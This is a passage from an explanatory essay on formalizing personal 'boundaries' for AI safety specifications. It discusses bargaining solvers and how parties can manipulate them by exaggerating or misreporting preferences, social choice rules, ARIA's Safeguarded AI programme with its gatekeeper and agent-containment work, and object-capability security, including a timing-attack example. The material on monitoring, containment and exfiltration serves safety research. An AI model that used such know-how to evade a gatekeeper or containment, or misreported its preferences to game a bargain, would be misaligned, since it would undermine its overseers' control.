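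A party can also refuse on principle to give in to threats. One reader quoted the economist David Friedman, who says he would refuse to pay a neighbour who demanded a modest tribute for not playing a trumpet fanfare at 3 a.m. every day. He would refuse even if defending himself in court cost more than the tribute. If the neighbour knows this, making the threat is pointless. A bargaining solver could do the equivalent by ignoring any worsening of the disagreement point that a party would bring about only to gain leverage. But then someone has to decide whether the nurses would answer bells slowly to gain leverage or because they are short of staff.

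### Scales and false reports

The solver's only information about people's preferences is what they report. In a comment on his post *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch considers several parties merging their utility functions into one, either by multiplying them, as in Nash bargaining, or by adding them, as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Either way, one party might have changed itself into a "utility monster", with hugely exaggerated preferences, to exploit the merger.

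Addition is especially easy to exploit. On the ward, the slow policy has the largest sum, 10.5 against 10 for the escorted one. If the patients double all their numbers, the sums become 16.5 and 20, and the escorted policy is chosen instead. The Nash product doubles for every policy, so the choice doesn't change. This assumes that the disagreement point is at zero, but the axiom on rescaling covers the other cases. Critch cites Garrabrant's observation that multiplying is more like having a boundary and adding is more like not having one. If one party gains nothing, the product is zero however much the others gain, whereas in a sum the others' gains can make up for it.

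Ignoring scale also means ignoring how much is at stake. Suppose the patients' numbers represent their chance of surviving the night, and the nurses' how far they have to walk. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would treat this exactly like a disagreement between two groups about noise. The hospital can address the most serious risks by bargaining only over policies with a low probability of violation, but then the parties have to agree on that probability some other way.

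The coco solution puts everyone's utility on a common scale by measuring it in money. A commenter argued that this doesn't require comparing how much different people care, only that the sums are small enough for utility to rise in proportion to money. Another replied that the sums are far too large for that to hold in the cases that matter most, such as superintelligent systems dividing up the universe.

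Parties can still manipulate Nash bargaining by misreporting how much they like a compromise. Suppose the patients claim that the slow policy is worth only 2 to them instead of 6. The solver then uses the escorted policy with probability 3/8, and the patients' true utility rises from 6 to 7.5. If the nurses also claim that the slow policy is worth only 1 to them, it no longer looks better than a lottery between the other two. The solver then tosses a coin between the fast and escorted policies, which gives the patients a true utility of 5 and the nurses 2.5, less than each would have received if both had told the truth.

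Critch expects boundaries to play a special role in bargaining partly because other people can verify them. Different observers can measure how much information crosses a boundary, but they can infer preferences only from behaviour. Verification would help enforce an agreement, since both sides could check whether the robot went behind a curtain. It wouldn't prevent the false reports in the example, because the patients lied about how much they valued a policy, and no measurement at the curtain would expose that.

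### Parties with different beliefs

Stakeholders may also disagree about the facts. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch discussed a result about two parties who jointly build an AI agent. It shows that if no other agent would look better to both parties, the one they build must increasingly favour the preferences of whichever party's beliefs turn out to be more accurate.

To see why, suppose the patients think the floor will be wet on 80 percent of nights and the nurses think 20 percent. They agree in advance to maximize the sum of their expected utilities, each calculated with their own beliefs. On a wet night, the quantity to maximize is

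0.8 × u_patients + 0.2 × u_nurses,

so the patients' wishes count four times as much as the nurses'. On a dry night it is the other way round. Both sides like this arrangement because each expects to have more influence on most nights. But if neither side revises its beliefs, after three wet nights in a row the patients' wishes count 64 times as much.

This could be dangerous in a safety specification, because people who are bad at forecasting would lose influence over what happens to their own bodies. Dalrymple's plan avoids some of this by having everyone review one shared world model. But he doesn't expect them to agree on all of it, since the version-control system has to record where they "agree to disagree".

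### People without a seat

The Nash product includes only the parties to the bargaining. If no one represents the cleaners, the solver will accept any risk to them in exchange for a slight gain for someone else. A prohibition on violating anyone's boundary would still protect them, which is a reason to apply it before the bargaining starts. Dalrymple's idea of using boundaries to identify humans as players would include each cleaner in the bargaining, but not a dog or people born later.

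The Nash solution also depends on how many representatives each group has. If day patients and night patients have separate representatives with the same preferences, the patients' gain counts twice in the product. The solution moves from (6, 4.5) to (6.67, 3.75), even though nobody's preferences have changed. To avoid this, someone has to decide which groups count as one party.

The commenter who raised the problem of heretics concluded that an acceptable AI must give each person meaningful influence over whether it adopts preferences about her. Heretics could then veto other people's wish to see them suffer, and the commenter accepted that people with such wishes would find this abhorrent. The condition is close to a boundary around each person, although the commenter admitted that many borderline cases would be arbitrary. For example, if a patient prefers that the robot wait outside while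 her neighbour sleeps, it isn't clear whether the preference is about her or her neighbour.

### ARIA's call for proposals

In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme at ARIA invited proposals for research on how society should govern the systems the programme hopes to build. The call, Technical Area 1.4, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. One question was which bargaining solutions or social choice mechanisms could best deal with "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. Social choice mechanisms are rules, such as voting systems, that turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

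The call suggests two approaches. Researchers could combine several "reach-avoid" specifications, which require a system to reach a goal without entering forbidden states, into one function that scores trajectories. Or they could look for efficient ways to search the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal results, and find the bargain on it. The ward example avoids this difficulty because it has only three policies. If the weights vary in steps of 10 percent, there are 66 ways to weight the preferences of three groups but 92,378 ways for ten, and training a policy for each would take a great deal of computation.

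Another question is how to find out what risks a society accepts. The call mentions the risk curves used in aviation and nuclear energy, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. With such a curve, the hospital could treat one accident that kills fifty people differently from fifty accidents that kill one person each. But patients and nurses would have to agree on a whole curve instead of a single threshold.

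One of the six teams that Dalrymple's programme funded works on Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI). Markus Brill leads it, with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. They plan to develop methods for eliciting people's risk thresholds and safety conditions and combining them into specifications. Heitzig and Holliday had already co-written *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which argues that social choice theory is well suited to handling conflicting human input about how AI should behave. ARIA's call cites the paper in its question about bargaining.

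### Deciding what to rule out

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of which options a society should consent to at all, rather than from bargaining. Each voter reports how much she likes every option and which ones she finds acceptable. The resulting set can contain any number of options, and a later step decides which to carry out. On the ward, the voters could first rule out unacceptable policies and then let the solver bargain over the rest.

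Dong and colleagues give three reasons to rule an option out: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. For the first reason, they prove that a fixed approval threshold, such as 60 percent, is the only kind of rule that satisfies four conditions. The verdict on an option must not depend on the other options, options that everyone values equally must get the same verdict, all voters must count equally, and extra approval must never cause an option to fail.

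A threshold can't distinguish scattered mild objections from a minority's shared and serious ones. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a concept by the economist Hervé Moulin. In their version, the Disapproval Veto Core, a group S of the n voters can block option c if

- every member of S finds c unacceptable, and
- the options that all members of S prefer to c make up more than a fraction 1 − |S|/n of all options.

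Suppose ten stakeholders consider ten policies, and seven approve of the fast robot. The other three, patients with brittle bones, find it unacceptable and all prefer the same eight policies to it. Since 8/10 is more than 1 − 3/10, they can block it, even though it would pass a 60 percent approval threshold. One patient alone couldn't block any policy here, because she would have to prefer more than nine policies to it, and there are only nine others.

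Moulin showed that if a group has more veto power than its share of the voters, every option may be vetoed. The approval condition is needed because Moulin's original rule can give very bad results when applied to consent. Dong and colleagues describe a case where the rule selects only an option that nobody approves of, even though almost everyone approves of almost every option.

Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this veto depends on who chooses the list of policies. If someone adds ten policies that the three patients like even less than the fast robot, the patients prefer only eight of the twenty policies to it. That is 40 percent, and they need more than 70 percent to block the fast robot, so they no longer can.

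Dong and colleagues combine the first two principles using a game in which each voter has a budget for blocking options. They change the budgets and prices to get an Approval-Weighted Veto Core, in which a minority's power to block depends on how many people approve of the options it challenges. This core protects minorities and requires every surviving option to have majority approval. A further filter removes any option that is clearly worse than another, so the combination satisfies all three principles.

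They then tested various rules on five datasets about political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. On every dataset, rules that can violate a principle in theory did so in practice. This suggests that the principles matter for real preferences, but these datasets involve a different task from asking patients to choose between violation probabilities of one in a million and one in ten million.

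A robot's possible policies are also too numerous to list. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy is then a point in a many-sided geometric shape, and the volume of a region measures the share of all policies it contains. A patient can say that a policy is in her top 10 percent without anyone comparing her utility with a nurse's, which makes it possible to apply methods such as approval voting to policies. Stakeholders can no longer gain by adding near-copies of a policy to a list, but the volumes depend on which states and actions the modeller chose to distinguish.

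### Voting and deliberation

Voting doesn't need a disagreement point, and people only have to report which options they prefer. But a majority may give a minority nothing. If most voters on the ward are patients who vote for their favourite policy, the escorted policy wins and the nurses get zero. Other rules give other results for the same three policies:

| Rule | Patients | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
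| Majority vote, mostly patients | 10 | 0 |
| Majority vote, mostly nurses | 0 | 5 |
| Largest sum | 6 | 4.5 |
| Nash, from (0, 0) | 6 | 4.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, from (0, 0) | 6.92 | 3.46 |
| Best result for the worse-off party | 4.62 | 4.62 |

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that such rules express different moral priorities, so accuracy in predicting people's preferences isn't enough to choose between them. It recommends that researchers also report who defined a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. People can at least see which rule an explicit solver uses. Language models usually learn from human feedback through a trained scoring function, which combines conflicting judgements less visibly. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), researchers have identified conditions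 under which such methods provably violate desirable properties of collective decisions.

Deliberation, in which people discuss the options before deciding, can change both their preferences and the options. The nurses might explain that they dislike escorting the robot only because it has to wait for the lift. If the hospital then gives the robot priority in the lift, the escorted policy might be worth 3 to them instead of 0, the same improvement they get from the padded robot. A bargaining solver wouldn't find this option because it takes the preferences and policies as given. In its call, ARIA asks which tools would best support representative deliberation about specifications and acceptable risks, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a funded team on deliberative specifications.

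But deliberation may end without agreement, and it favours people who have the time and confidence to speak. A patient who stays for one night will probably miss it. In davidad's plan, AI services also help people set the agenda and express what they want. A persuasive system could therefore shape their preferences before the bargaining starts, and the solver would then find a fair compromise between those shaped preferences.

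Davidad's plan ends with a vote, which can affect the bargaining. Suppose the patients have 60 percent of the votes in the final review. They can reject the slow policy and demand an escort every night, while the nurses can't reject anything by themselves. If the hospital keeps the old system until a bargain passes, how much the patients can demand depends on how long they can wait without a robot, and the solver's disagreement point would have to reflect that.

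## What the Safeguarded AI programme took up

*Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* records that in 2022 Dalrymple was optimistic about the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, largely because Critch and Garrabrant had made progress in formalizing boundaries. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which now has £59 million, took up much of Dalrymple's plan, but neither version of the programme's thesis uses boundaries in Critch's sense, even in the appendices.

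| Part of the plan | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Formal world models that people can audit | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty that no single probability can describe | Yes | Yes |
| An upper limit on the probability of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Bargaining between stakeholders | Yes | Yes |
| A separate effort to train AI for this approach | Yes | Dropped |
| Boundaries around people | No | No |

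Neither thesis gives a reason for leaving boundaries out. In February 2024, the month ARIA published the first version, Dalrymple still hoped to use boundaries to formalize prohibitions on harming people and disrespecting their autonomy, so he hadn't lost interest in them. More likely, they were left out because the programme had to demonstrate something else.

### The case for a gatekeeper

In the first thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI system's possible actions and keeps that system within agreed limits. On the ward, the gatekeeper would sit between the robot's controller and its motors. Adapted versions of the most advanced AI models would help build the gatekeeper. One would draft the world model with human experts, another would search for proofs, and a third would become a controller simple enough to verify.

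Dalrymple wanted to convince governments and companies that this approach was worth waiting for. In an appendix, he models their choice as a game between two rivals. Each can restrict superhuman AI to systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over, or deploy it without them. At a discount rate of 5.33 percent a year, a ten-year restriction under which AI yields 16.9 percent of its unrestricted value would still preserve about 66 percent of the long-run value. Each rival would then do best to accept the restriction if the other did too. But Dalrymple thought people expected the restriction to last closer to 30 years, with AI yielding about 3 percent of its unrestricted value. At the same discount rate, that would preserve only about 23 percent of the long-run value, and both rivals would prefer to deploy AI without the guarantees.

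To change those expectations, the programme had to show fairly soon that guarantees were compatible with making money. Dalrymple therefore looked for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. He also wanted expert agreement on how the system works, sufficiently detailed measurements of it, and an existing controller for comparison. A power grid meets these conditions much better than a patient's boundary does, since researchers still disagree about how to define the boundary and nobody can measure the complete state of a patient's skin.

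### What counts as harm

Dalrymple's main examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimizing clinical trials and allocating mobile network capacity. He gives "Injured" as an example of a predicate, but leaves the people working on each application to define their own.

For a power grid, an engineer might use the predicate "the frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz". Operators already measure the frequency, and everyone can agree on whether it has left the range. The predicate doesn't mention people, although a blackout can kill a patient who depends on a ventilator. By Dalrymple's criterion, the blackout probably wouldn't violate the patient's boundary, just as destroying someone's food sources almost surely wouldn't. Electricity and medicine, like clean water and air, would need their own clauses in the specification. The programme therefore began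 mostly with the part of the specification that boundaries were never expected to cover.

A clinical trial comes closer to Critch's concerns, because needles and drugs cross the participants' boundaries. A predicate could count serious side effects, and the model could record whether participants signed a consent form without having to represent how they decided. Both theses also list medical devices and robots in human environments as possible applications, so a team working on the ward robot could have proposed a boundary predicate.

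The programme also narrowed the guard's role. In April 2024, Dalrymple described a distant goal of a global network of AI systems that would stop all other AI systems, and each other, from causing catastrophes. The network resembles his night watchman, but it would enforce limits on catastrophic risk instead of preventing every boundary violation. For the programme itself, he wanted specifications to focus on harm caused by the certified system, so a ward robot wouldn't have to stop a visitor from attacking a patient.

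### A language for many kinds of model

The robot's position changes continuously, but its software switches instantly between driving and braking. Engineers can estimate how often its wheels slip, but perhaps nobody can defend a probability that the hospital will be short of nurses next winter. Uncertainty with a probability is often called Bayesian, and uncertainty without one is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

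The first part of the programme, Technical Area 1.1, aimed to create a language for describing all of this in one model. In the call for proposals, Dalrymple offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. He wanted the language to cover differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets (diagrams of how things such as orders or spare parts move between stages). He also wanted it to represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. The teams' work was meant to lead to a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Dalrymple hoped that, at best, it would do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970 did for databases.

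Dalrymple started with credal sets to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. He also wanted models to be able to leave some questions open. For example, a model might assign a 97 percent probability to the robot avoiding a patient and 1 percent to a collision, leaving the other 2 percent unassigned. A cautious verifier then has to treat the collision risk as 3 percent. Dalrymple notes that two groups had independently found nearly the same mathematical structure for this, one of them motivated entirely by AI safety.

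He deliberately left the kinds of things in the world out of the language. Human experts and AI assistants would add those, such as patients or power lines, when they wrote a model. This fits his plan to have people label boundaries afterwards, so the lack of a built-in concept of boundaries doesn't mean he had rejected the idea.

The call does use the word "boundaries", but in another sense. Dalrymple wanted to combine models of systems that exist side by side and have "interfaces" or "boundaries" on which they must agree. If the robot's model has it pushing a patient's hand with a force of five newtons, the patient's model must include the same force on her hand. This condition does not rule out harm, because both models could agree on a force that breaks her wrist.

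Another requested feature would let people prove, in the language, that a coarse model safely summarizes a detailed one. This could help when models draw boundaries differently, such as with and without the insulin pump. If the coarse model allows for everything the detailed one can do, and "violation" means the same in both, then ruling out violations in the coarse model rules them out in the detailed one. Someone would still have to decide whether the pump falls inside the patient's boundary.

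### Writing a boundary in that language

A limit on how hard the robot presses on a patient's skin would be easy to write in this language. A limit on infiltration is harder to express, because Dalrymple asked for a language that could handle certificates for combinations of linear inequalities between probabilities, but the formula for infiltration contains logarithms, which make the limit nonlinear.

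Neither thesis tries to express Critch's definition, but his decision rule r offers a way to do it. Suppose the hospital fixes a rule for a patient, chooses a tolerance δ, and requires for every state of the patient and the room that

r(v′, a′ | v, a, p) − δ ≤ P(v′, a′ | v, a, p, e) ≤ r(v′, a′ | v, a, p) + δ.

v, a and p are the current states of her viscera, active boundary and passive boundary, e is the state of the room, and v′ and a′ are the states of her viscera and active boundary one step later. This bound has the form of the claims ARIA wants to certify. Since e appears only in the middle term, a change in the room that hasn't reached her senses can shift the probability of any next state by at most 2δ.

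In the earlier four-bit example, the environment overwrites the viscera one time in ten. The viscera therefore match the passive boundary with probability 1 if the environment matches it and 0.9 if it doesn't. With a rule that predicts 0.95, the example passes at a tolerance of 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.01, it fails whatever the rule predicts, because no number is within 0.01 of both 0.9 and 1.

This requirement also avoids a weakness of infiltration, which can fail to detect that a robot is crushing a patient's wrist if it does so at the same time every night. Even if the robot's schedule is predictable, the verifier would compare what happens to the patient when the robot is at her wrist with what happens when it is in the corridor.

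"Every state of the room" is too strict because it includes one in which the ceiling is falling on her. The hospital would have to limit the requirement to states the robot could bring about. It would also need labels for her viscera and boundary, and the rule itself, which has to be a usable prediction of how a person behaves. Even then, a lie or a poison that reaches her through the passive boundary wouldn't violate the requirement. The language could therefore express a boundary once someone has defined it, but most of the difficulties are in defining it.

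### The funded projects

ARIA lists 22 projects on the theory of the language, and none of their titles mentions boundaries. By August 2026, according to ARIA, 15 were active and seven had closed. Titles don't reveal everything a team works on, but a few of the projects have some connection to the problem:

- David Jaz Myers works on the theory of systems and interfaces that the Topos Institute account of the April 2024 workshop drew on.
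- Sam Staton's project uses categorical probability, which can express the conditional independence that Markov blankets require.
- Fernando Rosas studies world models at several scales using computational mechanics, which groups past histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. This might help show which large-scale variables a model of a patient needs.

The application projects were further from Critch's idea. ARIA reports that one team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes another team, which planned to provide quantitative guarantees for AI systems that help run business processes. Its leaders, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, intended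 to use PRISM, an existing tool for verifying probabilistic models. The harm from a late delivery or a wrongly approved invoice is fairly easy to define without defining a person's boundaries.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers. It funded up to five teams to prepare full proposals and published the call for the main phase on 25 June 2025. Five months later, it announced that it had cancelled the effort.

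Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). For a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop, he quickly agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking models and proofs, and widened their scope to include software and hardware.

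This reasoning is plausible for proof search, because a checker can reject a wrong proof whoever wrote it. It is less convincing for specifications. A better AI model may draft a definition of a patient's boundary more quickly, but the hospital cannot use a checker to confirm that the definition is right.

Dalrymple was still programme director at the time of the interview. By May 2026, he had become technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, had succeeded him. ARIA describes the change as Dalrymple's decision.

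ARIA also cancelled its next call for applications in physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the possibility that developers wouldn't make high-risk AI with both good and harmful uses openly available. ARIA says progress since then has proved this hypothesis false. Existing projects could finish, and a few might get extensions.

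In the new thesis, Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's original plan depended on a coalition agreeing on what a very powerful system must not do. The programme's tools should now be useful even if the rivals in his game race. For example, a water company can benefit from a verified firewall whether or not anyone else installs one.

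The cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026 offered £20 million to teams working in eight-week sprints, as ARIA staff explain in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Some teams would build software with machine-checked proofs of its security, while others would attack it. ARIA has since funded eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. On 4 September, it opened a rolling call for more teams to build such software. ARIA set the first cut-off for 31 October and promised decisions by 30 November.

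The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again that year. She still hopes to reach physical systems, so a boundary specification for a robot could fit the programme, but it is no longer close to the work being funded first.

### Software boundaries and bodily ones

The April 2023 post *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* compares Critch's idea with object capabilities, a computer security approach that divides a program into sealed units called objects. An object can't read or change another's contents. It can send requests only to objects it holds a reference to, and the receiving object's code determines the response.

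Programmers combine this with the principle of least authority, which means granting only the permissions a task requires. In the post's example, you hand a courier the parcel instead of letting him into your house. On the ward, the robot's software might receive permission to open one drawer of the medicine cabinet once. This would limit the damage if the software went wrong, and nobody would have to define the patient's boundary first.

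The post focuses on what the two kinds of boundary share and doesn't discuss a difference that matters for a safety specification. Engineers design software boundaries and write them down, but they have to infer a patient's boundaries.

| | Firewall | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the boundary? | Where the designers put it | Where a model of her body suggests |
| What may cross it? | Messages that match written rules | Air, food, speech and, with consent, a surgeon's knife |
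| What if a harmful route turns up? | Engineers can change the firewall | Other people and machines usually have to change |

For a firewall, the designers have therefore already completed much of the second and third steps of a boundary specification. The property to prove might be that no message enters a water company's network without a valid signature. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was such a firewall, to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

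But a written interface can be incomplete. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while one who can't may need up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The program has sent only the messages its designers allowed, so a proof about those messages wouldn't cover the leak. Finding it requires modelling how long the computer takes, which is closer to finding a patient's boundary in a model of her body. Once engineers know about the leak, they can make every check take the same time, but a hospital can't redesign a patient so that only honest people can persuade her.

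One reader of the post suggested a measure that wouldn't depend on a written interface. An agent would violate a boundary if its behaviour made others less able to predict, and therefore plan, their own future. This would count many injuries as violations, but it could miss the case where the robot locks a patient in her room, because she may still be able to predict her day very well.

The post treats requests as the software equivalent of consent. It lists programming interfaces, spoken consent and administrator logins as existing boundary protocols, and raises the question of how to extend Critch's mathematics to cover them. Logins are easy to formalize because the system checks only whether someone has the right password, so a thief who tricks the administrator into revealing it also gets in. Similarly, if a hospital checked only for a signed consent form before surgery, the surgeon who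 lied about a harmless lump would pass.

ARIA's work on containing AI agents draws the boundary around the AI system instead of the person. The main concern is then what Critch calls exfiltration, and engineers can build the boundary themselves. It might stop the ward robot's software from taking over the hospital's network. But the robot must still be allowed to move its arm, and whether that movement hurts anyone depends on where the patient is.
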